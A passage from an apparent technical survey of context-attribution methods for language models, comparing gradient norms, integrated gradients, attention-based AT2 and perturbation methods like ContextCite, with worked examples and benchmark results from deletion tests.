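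Backpropagation computes the gradients by running the model forwards on the context, question and response, then working backwards from the log-probability through each layer with the chain rule. One backward pass gives the gradient for every token in the context, but for only one statement, so tracing ten sentences of an answer takes ten backward passes. Leave-one-out and ContextCite can score all ten sentences using the same set of model runs.

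The estimate is reliable only for small changes to the embedding. The gradient gives only the slope at the starting point, but as a word is gradually removed, the log-probability may rise steeply for part of the way and hardly change for the rest. *Interpreting Language Models with Contrastive Explanations* (Yin and Neubig, 2022) describes gradients as approximating the effect of erasing text, usually with less computation.

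### Gradient norms

To rank tokens, a method needs one number per token instead of a list. One option is the size of the gradient, which researchers measure with either of two norms:

$$\|g_i\|_1 = \sum_k |g_{ik}| \qquad\qquad \|g_i\|_2 = \sqrt{\sum_k g_{ik}^2}$$

For the gradient (3, −4), the L1 norm is 7 and the L2 norm is 5. The L2 norm is the rate at which the log-probability rises if the embedding moves in the direction that raises it fastest. The L1 norm is the rate if every number in the embedding moves by the same amount, up or down, whichever raises the log-probability. A gradient of (5, 0) also has an L2 norm of 5, but its L1 norm is 5 rather than 7. Among tokens with the same L2 norm, the L1 norm therefore gives higher scores to those whose gradients are spread over many parts of the embedding. Yin and Neubig use the L1 norm, as does *TracLLM* (Wang, Zou and colleagues, 2025),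 while Token Highlighter uses the L2 norm.

A norm has no sign. If the gradient for "black" were (−3, 4), every small change would have the opposite effect, but the norms would still be 7 and 5. Suppose a model answers that a bridge opened in 1937, and one passage in its context gives that date while another gives 1936. Small changes to either passage could affect the probability of "1937", so both may have large norms. The scores then can't distinguish the passage that made the answer more likely from the one that made it less likely. Someone checking the answer would want to see both, but highlighting the second as a source for the date would be misleading, because it is a reason to doubt that date. Yin and Neubig left gradient norms out of a study with human readers partly because norms give no direction.

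Gradient norms also ignore the difference between the token's embedding and whatever would replace it. They measure the effect of whichever small change to the embedding matters most, which may be very different from the effect of removing the token.

### Gradient times input

Multiplying the gradient by the embedding gives a score with a sign:

$$g_i \cdot x_i = \sum_k g_{ik}\, x_{ik}$$

The score for "black" is 3 × 0.5 + (−4) × (−0.2) = 2.3. If the gradient were reversed, the score would be −2.3, so its sign shows whether a word made the statement more or less likely.

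Shrikumar, Greenside and Kundaje (2017), in *Learning Important Features Through Propagating Activation Differences*, point out that gradient times input is a first-order estimate of how the output would change if the input were set to zero. A score of 2.3 for "black" therefore predicts that replacing its embedding with zeros would lower the log-probability by 2.3. This resembles a leave-one-out score, but it can be inaccurate because it extrapolates from the slope at the actual embedding, which is far from zero. Zeroing an embedding also differs from removing the word, because the token still takes up a place in the sequence.

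Even a good estimate may not explain why the model chose one word over another. Yin and Neubig asked why the small model GPT-2 completes "Can you stop the dog from" with "barking". Gradient times input usually gives the highest score to the last word before the prediction, here "from". That word matters because it requires a verb ending in "-ing", but it doesn't explain why the model chose "barking" over "walking".

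Their solution was to take the gradient of a difference between two outputs:

$$g_i^* = \nabla_{x_i}\big(q(y_t \mid x) - q(y_f \mid x)\big)$$

where $q$ is the model's output for a token, $y_t$ is the token it predicted and $y_f$ is an alternative. When the alternative is "crying", the word "dog" stands out. When it is "walking", "stop" does.

Yin and Neubig tested this on GPT-2 and GPT-Neo, using sentences in which a known word determines the grammatically correct next word, such as "teenagers" in "Many teenagers were helping themselves." Ordinary scores did not always identify the known word better than random scores. Contrastive scores usually did, and their advantage over ordinary scores tended to grow with the distance between the known word and the prediction. Both models are small and old, and choosing between "themselves" and "herself" is far simpler than answering from documents.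 But evidence in a retrieved passage is usually far from the answer, so asking "why 1937 and not 1936?" may work better than asking "why 1937?"

### Integrated gradients

A gradient is zero wherever the output is flat, even if the input was needed to reach that output. In the earlier example of two passages that state the same fact, the output is $f(a, b) = \min(1, a + b)$. With both present, reducing $a$ or $b$ slightly leaves the output at 1, so the gradient and gradient times input are 0 for both passages. Shrikumar and colleagues use the same kind of example to show that gradients and the removal of single inputs fail for the same reason.

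Integrated gradients, the method that Sundararajan, Taly and Yan (2017) introduced in *Axiomatic Attribution for Deep Networks*, avoids this by measuring the slope at many points. It starts from a baseline $x'$, an input that stands for the absence of information, and moves in a straight line to the real input $x$. If $F$ is the output, such as the log-probability of the statement, the score of token $i$ is

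$$\text{IG}_i = (x_i - x'_i) \cdot \int_0^1 \nabla_{x_i} F\big(x' + \alpha(x - x')\big)\, d\alpha$$

where $\alpha$ is the fraction of the distance covered.

In the example, the line runs from (0, 0) to (1, 1). At a fraction $\alpha$ of the way, both inputs equal $\alpha$ and the output is $\min(1, 2\alpha)$. The slope with respect to $a$ is 1 for the first half of the line and 0 for the second half, so the integral is 0.5. The score is this integral times the change in the input, which is 1, so the score is 0.5 for $a$ and, by the same calculation, for $b$.

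The two scores add up to 1, the difference between the output at (1, 1) and the output at (0, 0). Sundararajan and colleagues call this property completeness, and it holds for any function that is smooth enough. With five copies of the fact, the output levels off a fifth of the way along the line, and each copy gets 0.2. Shapley values divide the credit the same way.

Each passage also gets 0.5 if the model needs both of them, making the output $a \times b$, as with Shapley values. The plain gradient is then 1 for each passage, whereas it is 0 for duplicates, so computing both kinds of score can reveal duplicates.

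Software approximates the integral by averaging the gradient over $m$ evenly spaced points:

$$\text{IG}_i \approx (x_i - x'_i) \cdot \frac{1}{m}\sum_{k=1}^{m} \nabla_{x_i} F\Big(x' + \frac{k}{m}(x - x')\Big)$$

Sundararajan and colleagues found that 20 to 300 points usually brought the result within 5% of the true value, although a translation system needed 100 to 1,000. Completeness means the scores should add up to roughly the difference between the two outputs, so if they don't, the user should add more points.

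The scores also depend on the baseline. For text, Sundararajan and colleagues recommend all-zero embeddings. No real text produces such an input, but they argue that it works because training tends to give unimportant words small embeddings. In *Quantifying Retriever-Generator Alignment in RAG with Local Explanations*, Randl, Rocchietti and colleagues (2026) compared several baselines and got the best results by replacing ordinary tokens with the unknown-word token. They tested this on retrievers, which search for passages, so the best baseline for a model that writes answers could be different.

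For context attribution, it makes sense to change only the context's embeddings and keep the question and the response so far fixed. The scores then add up to the difference between the statement's log-probability with the full context and with a blank one. But at most points on the line between the blank and full contexts, every word's embedding is somewhere between its blank and actual values, and language models aren't trained on such inputs. Ablations can leave the text disjointed, but it still consists of actual words.

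### Why near-certain words contribute so little

Flat regions also arise when the context states a fact only once, because a probability can't rise above 1. Before a language model outputs probabilities, it gives every token in its vocabulary a raw score. *What Shared Prefixes Hide* (2026) includes a proof that if the model gives a token probability $q$, the gradient of that token's log-probability with respect to the raw scores has an L2 norm between $1 - q$ and about $1.41(1 - q)$. The gradient for the context passes through these raw scores, so it also tends to shrink as $q$ approaches 1.

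Suppose the model writes "The bridge opened in 1937", taking the date from a passage. It gives "1937" a probability of 0.999 but "opened" only 0.4, because it might have written "was completed" instead. The norm is then at least 0.6 for "opened" and at most 0.0014 for "1937", a ratio of more than 400. The statement's gradient is the sum of its tokens' gradients, so it mostly reflects the choice of verb unless the raw scores are hundreds of times more sensitive to the context at "1937". A reader who selects this sentence probably wants to know where the date came from.

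If deleting the passage lowers the probability of "1937" from 0.999 to 0.01, the leave-one-out score for that word is 4.6. Let $a$ be 1 when the passage is present and 0 when it is absent, and assume that the word's logit (log-odds) rises linearly from $a = 0$ to $a = 1$. Gradient times input is then about 0.01, which is roughly 400 times too small. Integrated gradients give the full 4.6, because they include the gradients at values of $a$ where the probability of "1937" is well below 1.

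A cheaper correction is to take the gradient of the log-odds, the same quantity that ContextCite predicts. Yu, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *Elucidating the Design Space of LM Data Attribution*, show how the two gradients are related for a single token with probability $p$:

$$\nabla \log p = (1 - p)\, \nabla \log\frac{p}{1-p}$$

Using the log-odds removes the factor $1 - p$, so the gradient no longer shrinks for tokens the model predicts confidently. In the bridge example, multiplying the gradient of the log-odds by the input gives 11.5, which matches the actual change in log-odds when the passage is removed.

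Yu and colleagues traced facts to training documents, not to the context. They trained Qwen3.5-4B, a small open model, on invented facts and checked whether attribution methods could find the documents it learned each fact from. In one test with 50 facts, 50 documents per fact and many distracting documents, a simple gradient method found 1% of the right documents with ordinary log-probabilities and 35% with log-odds. The equation also applies to gradients with respect to embeddings, so the same correction can be used for context attribution, but the size of the improvement may differ.

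### From token scores to sentence scores

Gradient methods score tokens, but readers usually want to know which sentence or passage mattered. Adding up the token scores favours long sources, because even unimportant tokens have norms above zero. If the scores are averaged instead, short sources are favoured, because the unimportant words in a long sentence lower its average even when it contains an important word. In the following example, a key word has a norm of 1, other words in sentences have norms of 0.1, and words in a heading have norms of 0.2.

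| Source | Tokens | Sum | Mean | Highest token |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Short sentence with the key word | 5 | 1.4 | 0.28 | 1.0 |
| Long sentence with the key word | 40 | 4.9 | 0.12 | 1.0 |
| Long irrelevant sentence | 40 | 4.0 | 0.10 | 0.1 |
| Irrelevant heading | 3 | 0.6 | 0.20 | 0.2 |

Summing the token scores ranks the long irrelevant sentence above the short sentence that contains the key word. Averaging them ranks the irrelevant heading above the long sentence that contains the key word. Taking the highest token score ranks all four passages correctly, but a single misleading token can then determine the score of a whole passage.

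Researchers combine the scores in different ways. Cohen-Wang and colleagues add up L1 norms in the gradient method they compare with ContextCite, and Wang and colleagues do the same. Token Highlighter averages L2 norms. *Explaining the Reasoning of Large Language Models Using Attribution Graphs* (2025) also averages over the output. It builds a table of the influence of every earlier token on every generated token, then averages the entries that link one sentence's tokens to another's. Results for gradient methods can therefore depend on how the scores were combined, particularly when sources vary widely in length.

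A compromise is to average only the highest-scoring tokens. In Yu and colleagues' test, using the top ten tokens of each document raised the share of correct documents from 1% to 30%, and combining this with log-odds raised it to 100%. The evidence for a fact was usually in a few tokens, so averaging over the whole document had diluted it. *Aligning What LLMs Do and Say* (2025) describes leaving out punctuation and formatting marks as another way to reduce noise.

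It makes sense to sum the token scores from gradient times input or integrated gradients over a sentence, because they estimate changes in the same output. The sum estimates the effect of blanking out the whole sentence, and the small positive and negative scores of irrelevant tokens partly cancel. With integrated gradients, the sum over all sources also equals the total effect of the context, which would not hold if the scores were averaged. Sums of gradient norms don't have this meaning. Perturbation methods don't need to combine token scores, since they can remove a whole sentence and measure the effect.

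### Attention weights

Attention is how a language model passes information from one token to another. Each layer contains several attention heads, which work in parallel. For the token that the model is currently processing, a head assigns a weight $\lambda_i$ to each token so far, with the weights adding up to 1. It then outputs

$$o = \sum_i \lambda_i v_i$$

where $v_i$ is a list of numbers, called a value vector, that the head computes from token $i$. Llama-3.1-8B has 32 layers with 32 heads each, so there are 1,024 weights between any word in the context and any word in the answer.

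The obvious way to score a source is to average these weights over all heads and layers, then sum over the source's tokens. This takes almost no extra compute because the model has already computed the weights while writing the answer. But when Cohen-Wang and colleagues tested averaged attention alongside ContextCite, it came close to ContextCite on Llama-3-8B and did poorly on Phi-3-mini, another small model, so users can't rely on it without knowing whether it works on their model.

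One reason is that heads do different things. *Learning to Attribute with Attention* (Cohen-Wang, Chuang and Madry, 2025) gives an example in which Phi-3.5-mini reads a report of a football game and states that kicker Neil Rackers's shortest field goal was 21 yards. One head in layer 19 puts high weights on "27", "21" and "25", the lengths of his three field goals, while two heads in other layers put most of their weight on seemingly unrelated words. An average treats all three heads as equally informative, and in this example it gave its highest score to an apparently arbitrary token.

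Attention weights also leave out part of the calculation. A head can give a token a high weight even when its value vector is small or irrelevant to the answer. After the first few layers, the vector at a token's position also includes information from earlier tokens, so a high weight on "Rackers" may reflect information from elsewhere in the text. Weights are never negative, so their average, like a norm, can't separate text that encouraged the statement from text that discouraged it.

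Huang and Chan (2026), in *Faithfulness Evaluation for Decoder-only LLM Attributions with Controlled Retained Information*, combine attention with gradients to bring the value vectors back in. Their method, Grad-ELLM, gives token $i$ the following score in each layer:

$$H_i = \max\Big(0,\ \sum_c w_c\, \lambda_i\, v_{ic}\Big)$$

Here $w_c$ is the gradient of the next token's raw score with respect to the $c$-th number in the attention output. A token scores highly only if it has a high weight and its value vector pushes the output towards the token the model wrote. Taking the maximum with zero discards negative results, so Grad-ELLM still doesn't identify text that made the answer less likely.

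### AT2: learning which heads to use

AT2, the method that Cohen-Wang, Chuang and Madry propose, uses ablations to learn how much each head's weights reveal about the effects of removing text. It starts with the attention that a statement $R$ pays to a source $s$ in head $h$ of layer $\ell$:

$$A_{\ell h}(s) = \frac{1}{|R|}\sum_{j \in R}\ \sum_{i \in s} \lambda_{\ell h}(i, j)$$

where $\lambda_{\ell h}(i, j)$ is the weight on context token $i$ when the model generates token $j$ of the statement. This adds the weights over the source and averages them over the statement. The source's score is then

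$$\tau(s) = \sum_{\ell}\sum_{h} \theta_{\ell h}\, A_{\ell h}(s)$$

with one coefficient $\theta_{\ell h}$ for each head. If all the coefficients are equal, the scores rank sources exactly as averaged attention does.

Training finds better coefficients in four steps:

1. Collect 2,000 examples, each with a context, a question and the model's response. These can come from the task of interest or from a general collection of instructions.
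2. For each example, run the model 32 times, with each token of the context having a 50% chance of removal. AT2 removes tokens by blocking attention to them, so the text keeps its original length.
3. Record the probability of a sentence from the original response in each run, and convert it to log-odds.
4. Predict the result of each run by adding up the scores of the tokens that remained. Adjust the coefficients until the predictions correlate as closely as possible with the actual results.

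The fourth step starts with equal coefficients and makes 1,000 small adjustments, each based on 512 examples. After this training, AT2's coefficients belong to the attention heads and stay the same across contexts, so scoring a new answer requires no ablations, whereas ContextCite has to fit new weights for every context.

Training AT2 takes about 64,000 forward passes, and the coefficients must be learned separately for each language model. Since ContextCite uses at least 32 forward passes per response, AT2 takes less total computation after roughly 2,000 responses. A company that checks thousands of answers a day from one model would reach that point quickly, but ContextCite is the better choice for a researcher examining twenty answers.

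AT2 also handles some repeated facts better than leave-one-out does. It uses attention from the original run, where every copy of the fact is present, so two copies can both score highly if useful heads attend to both. If the heads concentrate on one copy, the other will look unimportant.

Cohen-Wang and colleagues name two limitations of AT2's use of attention. AT2 doesn't account for interactions between tokens, such as when one sentence matters only if another is present. Attention also reflects all the outputs the model treated as likely, not only the one it produced. If a model gives "cat" a probability of 0.5 and "dog" 0.4, its heads will probably put weight on evidence for both, so evidence for "dog" may score highly even though the answer was "cat". Yin and Neubig's contrastive gradients address this second limitation directly.

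### What the methods cost

Cohen-Wang and colleagues timed AT2 on Llama-3.1-8B, using HotpotQA questions and a single A100 GPU. AT2 was more than twice as fast as one forward pass and eight times as fast as one backward pass. These timings include recalculating attention weights, which efficient software such as FlashAttention doesn't store.

| Method | Computation | Access needed |
|---|---|---|
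| Leave-one-out | One forward pass per source, plus one, for each response | Log-probabilities of the original response |
| ContextCite | At least 32 forward passes for each response | Log-probabilities of the original response |
| Gradient norm, gradient times input | One forward and one backward pass for each statement | Gradients |
| Integrated gradients | Usually 20 to 300 forward and backward passes for each statement | Gradients |
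| Averaged attention | Almost none beyond the original run | Attention weights |
| AT2 | Under half a forward pass for each statement, after about 64,000 for training | Attention weights, plus log-probabilities in training |

The timings imply that a backward pass took roughly four times as long as a forward pass. A simple gradient score therefore takes about as long as five forward passes, compared with ContextCite's 32. The real difference is smaller because each ContextCite run processes only about half the context, and it disappears if the user traces many statements from one response. Integrated gradients are usually slower, and even 20 points take about as long as 100 forward passes. Unlike the number of leave-one-out runs, though, the number of points doesn't have to grow with the number of sources.

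Computing gradients also takes more memory. A forward pass alone can discard most of a layer's intermediate results once the next layer has used them, but a backward pass needs them all. *Revisiting Long-context Modeling from Context Denoising Perspective* (2025) reports that a version of integrated gradients that stores attention weights and their gradients from every layer requires a great deal of GPU memory on long contexts. The paper substitutes the gradients of token embeddings, which needs less memory.

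Access to a model's weights may not be enough to use a gradient method if the software that runs the model computes only forward passes. In Wei and colleagues' toolkit, ICX360, both perturbation methods work with vLLM, a program that many organisations use to serve open models quickly. The gradient method works only with models loaded through the Hugging Face library, so an organisation that serves its model through vLLM would have to load a second copy to compute gradients.

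## Deletion tests: do the scores predict what removing text does?

Deletion tests remove the text that a method scored highly and measure how much less likely the original answer becomes. They don't require anyone to judge which text mattered, because they measure the deletion's effect on the model directly.

### Three measures

The top-k log-probability drop is the fall in a statement's log-probability when we delete a method's $k$ highest-scoring sources together:

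$$\text{drop}_k = \log p(R \mid C, Q) - \log p(R \mid C \setminus T_k, Q)$$

where $T_k$ is the set of those $k$ sources. A larger drop means that the method found more influential text.

The linear datamodeling score (LDS) tests all the scores at once. We delete random sets of sources and record the statement's probability each time. The method's prediction for each deletion is the sum of the remaining sources' scores. The LDS is the rank correlation between the predictions and the actual probabilities. It is 1 if the two are in the same order and −1 if the order is reversed.

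Suppose a context has three sentences, A, B and C, and the statement has a log-probability of −0.5 with all three present. Method 1 scores the sentences 4, 1 and 0, while Method 2 scores them 1, 2 and 0.

| Sentences kept | Actual log-probability | Prediction of Method 1 | Prediction of Method 2 |
|---|---|---|---|
| A and B | −0.6 | 5 | 3 |
| A and C | −1.5 | 4 | 1 |
| B and C | −4.5 | 1 | 2 |
| C only | −6.0 | 0 | 0 |

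Method 1 ranks A first, and deleting A lowers the log-probability from −0.5 to −4.5, a top-1 drop of 4. Method 2 ranks B first, and its top-1 drop is only 1. The top-2 drop is 5.5 for both methods, because both rank A and B in the top two. Method 1 puts the four deletions in the right order, so its LDS is 1. Method 2 ranks the wrong sentence first but still gets 0.8, because it swaps only the middle two deletions. Multiplying a method's scores by 100 would change neither measure, so a good result on either doesn't mean that a score of 4 predicts a drop of 4.

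The area under the perturbation curve depends on the whole ranking. We delete the sources one at a time, from highest score to lowest, and plot the statement's probability after each deletion. In the example, the first deletion leaves 2% of the original probability for Method 1 and 37% for Method 2. The second leaves 0.4% for both. Method 1's curve falls sooner, so the area under it is smaller, which is better. Some researchers plot the size of the change instead, and then a larger area is better. Monteiro Paes and colleagues test MExGen with such curves.

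### Gradient baselines against ContextCite and AT2

In 2024, Cohen-Wang and colleagues tested ContextCite on answers by Llama-3-8B and Phi-3-mini, using up to 1,000 examples each from TyDi QA, HotpotQA and CNN/DailyMail, a collection of news articles to summarise. They scored the sources separately for each sentence of a response, then averaged the LDS and the top-$k$ drops for $k$ of 1, 3 and 5. The baselines were leave-one-out, averaged attention, the L1 gradient norm and semantic similarity, which compares the embedding of each source with that of the statement.

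With only 32 ablations, ContextCite matched or beat every baseline. No method can beat leave-one-out at $k = 1$, because leave-one-out computes the top-1 drop for every source and picks the largest. At $k = 3$ or 5, other methods can beat it because it never removes several sources together.

Cohen-Wang and colleagues present the results as bar charts, which show the order of the methods but not exact values. The L1 norm was the best gradient baseline, ahead of gradient times input and slightly ahead of the L2 norm. ContextCite also beat the baselines in tests with Mistral-7B, with MS MARCO (a set of Bing queries and web passages), and in a smaller test on Llama-3-70B.

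Gradient times input did worse than gradient norms, even though its scores have a sign, which should help it avoid passages that contradict the statement. The lack of a sign is therefore unlikely to be the main reason that gradient norms did worse than ContextCite.

In 2025, Cohen-Wang and colleagues ran a similar comparison for AT2 on Llama-3.1-8B and Phi-3.5-mini. They took 400 examples from each of four datasets: CNN/DailyMail, HotpotQA, MS MARCO and Natural Questions, which pairs Google queries with Wikipedia articles. They scored single tokens and sentences, and measured the top-5 drop and the LDS. In the paper's bar charts, AT2 beat the L1 gradient norm and averaged attention, and was about as accurate as ContextCite's approach with many ablations. AT2 did about equally well whether its training examples came from the task or from a general collection of instructions.

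Averaged attention did badly on Phi-3.5-mini, while AT2 did well using the same attention weights because Cohen-Wang and colleagues trained its coefficients to predict the effects of ablations. They didn't train the gradient scores this way, so we can't infer from this result how well a trained gradient method would do.

Other perturbation methods sometimes outperform ContextCite. *Context Attribution with Multi-Armed Bandit Optimization* (2025) proposes CAMAB, which uses earlier results to decide which text to remove next, and compares methods using the same number of model calls for each. In one test, deleting each method's top three segments lowered the average log-likelihood by 0.917 for CAMAB, 0.879 for SHAP and 0.802 for ContextCite, compared with 0.107 for randomly chosen segments.

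### Why a slope can miss the effect of a deletion

Let $w_i$ be 0 when token $i$ is fully present and 1 when it is gone, and let $\phi$ be the statement's log-probability. If $\phi$ is smooth enough, the log-probability without token $i$ is

$$\phi(e_i) = \phi(0) + \frac{\partial \phi}{\partial w_i} + \frac{1}{2}\frac{\partial^2 \phi}{\partial w_i^2} + \cdots$$

where $e_i$ means that only token $i$ is gone and all the derivatives are taken at the full context. A plain gradient gives the first derivative and ignores the rest, which is why gradient times input was so far off in the earlier bridge example.

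The algorithm in *Sketching Language Models for Context Attribution* (Liaw, Mehta and colleagues, 2026) computes the first derivative for every token by backpropagation, then estimates the missing higher-order terms by measuring how the gradient changes along random directions. Where the estimate looks too uncertain, it removes the token and runs the model again.

Liaw and colleagues prove that the number of runs needed for a given accuracy doesn't grow with the length of the context, although each run takes more computation than an ordinary one. The proof assumes that the higher-order terms shrink quickly, a property they call stability. On Llama-3.2-1B, the terms shrank consistently with this assumption, and the algorithm estimated leave-one-out values accurately. Gradients can therefore predict the effects of deletions well if the method uses more than the first term, at least on a model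 of this size.

### Influence that passes through earlier sentences

ContextCite and AT2 keep the earlier part of the response fixed when they score a later part, and the deletion tests used to evaluate them do the same. Suppose a prompt reads, "Ann had 12 apples and bought 6 more. She gave half of them away." The model writes, "Ann had 18 apples. She kept 9." If we delete the first sentence of the prompt but keep "Ann had 18 apples" in the response, the model can still work out the 9. The deleted sentence therefore scores near zero for the final answer, and that score will pass a deletion test that also keeps "Ann had 18 apples".

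CAGE, which Walker and Ewetz propose in *Explaining the Reasoning of Large Language Models Using Attribution Graphs*, traces this indirect influence in three steps:

1. Use an existing attribution method to score each sentence of the response against all earlier text, including the response's own earlier sentences.
2. Replace negative scores with zero, then scale the scores for each sentence of the response so that they add up to 1.
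3. Treat the scores as links in a graph, multiply them along every path from a prompt sentence to the statement, and add up the results.

If $A$ is the table of scaled scores, with a row for each sentence and zeros in the rows for the prompt, the third step computes

$$Y = A + A^2 + A^3 + \cdots = A(I - A)^{-1}$$

where $I$ is the identity matrix. $A$ contains the direct links, $A^2$ the paths with one sentence in between, and so on.

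Suppose "Ann had 18 apples" gets 0.9 of its influence from the first prompt sentence and 0.1 from the second. "She kept 9" gets 0.1 from the first prompt sentence, 0.3 from the second and 0.6 from "Ann had 18 apples". The first prompt sentence then has a third as much direct influence on "She kept 9" as the second. CAGE adds the indirect influence through "Ann had 18 apples", so the first scores 0.1 + 0.6 × 0.9 = 0.64 and the second scores 0.3 + 0.6 × 0.1 = 0.36.

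Walker and Ewetz compared five attribution methods with and without the graph, using Llama 3 8B and Qwen 3 8B. They used 500 examples from each of two tasks: MorehopQA, whose questions require several steps of reasoning, and Facts, in which the model must repeat some of the facts in its prompt. They calculated the area under the perturbation curve in two ways, which gave 40 comparisons. CAGE did better in all of them, reducing the area by 11% on average. It also did better in all 80 comparisons in further tests with smaller models and arithmetic problems.

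Each comparison is between a method and the same method with the graph added, so the 40 wins don't show that CAGE is better than every other attribution method. Some margins were also tiny, such as one drop in area from 0.185 to 0.184.

Because of the scaling step, a statement's scores over the prompt always add up to 1, even if the model wrote the statement from parametric memory. CAGE therefore can't show that the context had little influence. Removing the scaling made the results worse because the values could grow very large along the paths.

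### Do deletion tests favour perturbation methods?

ContextCite fits its weights to random ablations, and the LDS measures how well those weights predict the effects of other random ablations. AT2 also learns from ablations, while gradient methods use none. One objection is that the test is circular, because it rewards perturbation methods for predicting the quantity they were built to measure.

Cohen-Wang and colleagues define influence as the effect of removal, so by their definition, measuring removal directly is an advantage of the method rather than a flaw in the test. This definition suits someone who wants to know what the model would have written without a passage. But gradient methods aren't necessarily worse at other tasks, such as finding every sentence that a calculation needs.

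Walker and Ewetz report results for both kinds of task. Their five methods include integrated gradients and a simple perturbation method that replaces one sentence at a time. Without the graph, perturbation had a smaller area under the standard curve than integrated gradients in 10 of 12 combinations of model and dataset. On MorehopQA with Llama 3 8B, for example, the areas were 0.341 for perturbation and 0.474 for integrated gradients.

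The perturbation method and the test both replaced sentences with end-of-sequence tokens, which normally mark the end of a text. This match probably doesn't fully explain the result, because ReAGent, a perturbation method that fills gaps with words predicted by another model, still did much better than integrated gradients, with an area of 0.358. Integrated gradients used only 20 points, the bottom of the range that Sundararajan and colleagues usually found sufficient, so more points might have helped.

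Walker and Ewetz also tested the arithmetic problems without deleting text. They added irrelevant sentences to each problem and measured coverage, the proportion of relevant sentences that received between 0.5 and 1.5 times an equal share of the total score. The table gives the results without the graph.

| Model | Deletion area, integrated gradients | Deletion area, perturbation | Coverage, integrated gradients | Coverage, perturbation |
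|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3 3B | 0.257 | 0.289 | 0.551 | 0.237 |
| Llama 3 8B | 0.429 | 0.285 | 0.160 | 0.262 |
| Qwen 3 4B | 0.310 | 0.238 | 0.382 | 0.191 |
| Qwen 3 8B | 0.204 | 0.195 | 0.582 | 0.230 |

Smaller areas and higher coverage are better. Perturbation did better on the deletion test for three of the four models, while integrated gradients did better on coverage for three of the four. For both Qwen models, which method did better depended on the test.

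Coverage has its own bias, because it is based on the assumption that all relevant sentences should score about the same. Part of the gap also came from indirect influence that perturbation missed. Adding CAGE's graph brought perturbation to 0.442 on Qwen 3 4B, slightly above the 0.414 for integrated gradients.

Deletion tests can also measure whether the answer is correct instead of how likely it is. Trinh and colleagues measure how much of the accuracy gained from the context remains when the model has only the top passages, and how much is lost when those passages are removed. On Llama 3 8B, the top passage chosen by TracLLM, a perturbation method for long contexts, preserved 50% of the gain, and removing it eliminated 75%. Both figures were 38% for ContextCite. With three passages, ContextCite had the better combined score, so the ranking depended on the number of passages. They did not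 test gradient methods.

### Unnatural inputs and unequal deletions

Deletion tests, like perturbation methods, may produce unnatural text. *From Plausible to Actionable* (2026) argues that altered inputs can trigger behaviour unrelated to the importance of the missing text, and that models may exploit hidden patterns in artificial replacements. For example, CAGE's test uses end-of-sequence tokens, and a prompt wouldn't normally contain several of them.

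Soft perturbation is meant to reduce this problem. It rescales a method's scores to between 0 and 1, then keeps each token's embedding with a probability equal to the token's score and otherwise replaces the embedding with zeros. Sufficiency measures how close the model's next-token probabilities stay to the originals. Comprehensiveness measures how far those probabilities move when high-scoring tokens are removed instead.

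Huang and Chan found a flaw in these measures: a method with higher scores on average keeps more words, which helps the model reproduce its original output. Their 2026 evaluation corrects this by raising every score to a power that makes the average equal a fixed target. For instance, squaring scores of 0.9, 0.5 and 0.1 gives 0.81, 0.25 and 0.01, which lowers the average from 0.5 to about 0.36. The order stays the same, but the test keeps fewer words. Huang and Chan repeat the test with targets from 5% to 95% and calculate the area under the resulting curve. A larger area is better.

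When Llama-3.1-8B classified IMDb film reviews as positive or negative, the correction moved three of the eight entries in the sufficiency ranking by six places each.

| Method | Words kept in the original test | Original sufficiency | Sufficiency with equal retention |
|---|---|---|---|
| Grad-ELLM | 62 | 0.138 | 0.590 |
| Random scores | 80 | 0.132 | 0.551 |
| Integrated gradients | 18 | 0.089 | 0.585 |
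| DeepLIFT | 20 | 0.087 | 0.574 |
| Plain gradient | 21 | 0.087 | 0.568 |
| Gradient times input | 19 | 0.086 | 0.570 |
| Last-layer attention | 17 | 0.052 | 0.603 |
| Value Zeroing | 8 | 0.032 | 0.592 |

DeepLIFT, from Shrikumar and colleagues, compares activations inside the model with those for a baseline input. Value Zeroing, a perturbation method, sets a token's value vectors to zero. Random scores fell from second place to last, while attention rose from seventh to first and Value Zeroing rose from last to second.

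Across five datasets, no method clearly led on sufficiency. On Llama, DeepLIFT averaged 0.505, gradient times input and integrated gradients 0.504, and Value Zeroing 0.495, compared with 0.427 for random scores. Gradient methods did much better here than in Cohen-Wang and colleagues' benchmarks, but this test may favour them because it sets embeddings to zero, and gradient times input estimates the effect of that change.

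The comprehensiveness results are harder to trust. Grad-ELLM, Huang and Chan's own method, had the highest average on both Llama-3.1-8B and Mistral-7B. But on SST2, a set of single sentences from film reviews, random scores did better than every method on Mistral, so high comprehensiveness on that dataset isn't good evidence that a method found the important words.

Huang and Chan also tried keeping the attention weights from the original run, so that the model couldn't redirect its attention after a word was removed. With the weights fixed, plain gradients, gradient times input and DeepLIFT had the three highest sufficiency averages on both models. This suggests that gradients predict the effect of removing a word's content better than they predict how the model will adapt to the removal. Equal retention still produces unnatural inputs, because no real text has all-zero embeddings.

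### Which gradient methods researchers have tested

Results vary as much within the perturbation and gradient families as between them. *Noiser* (2025) compares ten methods on six small models, including its own method, which adds limited noise to embeddings. On LongRA, a next-word prediction task, the faithfulness scores for Llama 3 8B were 4.22 for removing one token at a time, 3.72 for integrated gradients, 2.30 for LIME, 2.08 for gradient times input and 0.77 for SHAP. Higher is better, and perturbation and gradient methods alternate in this ranking. The averages over all six models are less reliable, because eight of the ten methods have identical scores for gemma-2-2B and gemma-2-9B to four decimal places, which looks like a copying error.

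| Gradient method | Comparisons that include it |
|---|---|
| L1 norm | ContextCite, AT2 |
| L2 norm | ContextCite |
| Gradient times input | ContextCite, Huang and Chan, *Noiser* |
| Integrated gradients | CAGE, Huang and Chan, *Noiser* |
| DeepLIFT | Huang and Chan, *Noiser* |
| Grad-ELLM | Huang and Chan |
| Contrastive gradients | None of these |
| Gradients of the log-odds | None of these |

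The benchmarks for ContextCite and AT2 tested only the simplest gradient methods, and always with ordinary log-probabilities. Gradients of the log-odds would be especially useful to test, because they correct for the way gradients shrink when the model is confident in its prediction, and they take no more model runs than the baselines that performed worse.

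## Summarisation: automated tests and readers' judgements

A short answer, such as a date, usually comes from one or two sentences of the context. A sentence in a summary is harder to trace because it can combine facts from all over a long article, often in new words.

### Many sources, repeated facts and new wording

In an example from Cohen-Wang and colleagues, Llama-3-70B summarises a news story about a gambling firm. One sentence of the summary states that the firm has deals with two football clubs, that the regulator suspended its licence and that its website is offline. ContextCite gave its highest scores to four sentences of the article:

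| Score | What the sentence reports |
|---|---|
| 26.3 | The football deals |
| 20.8 | The suspended licence |
| 11.0 | The football deals again, in nearly the same words |
| 8.0 | The website being offline |

No single sentence in the article supports the whole statement. The article also reports the football deals in two sentences, so leave-one-out could underrate both, while ContextCite's random ablations sometimes remove both at once.

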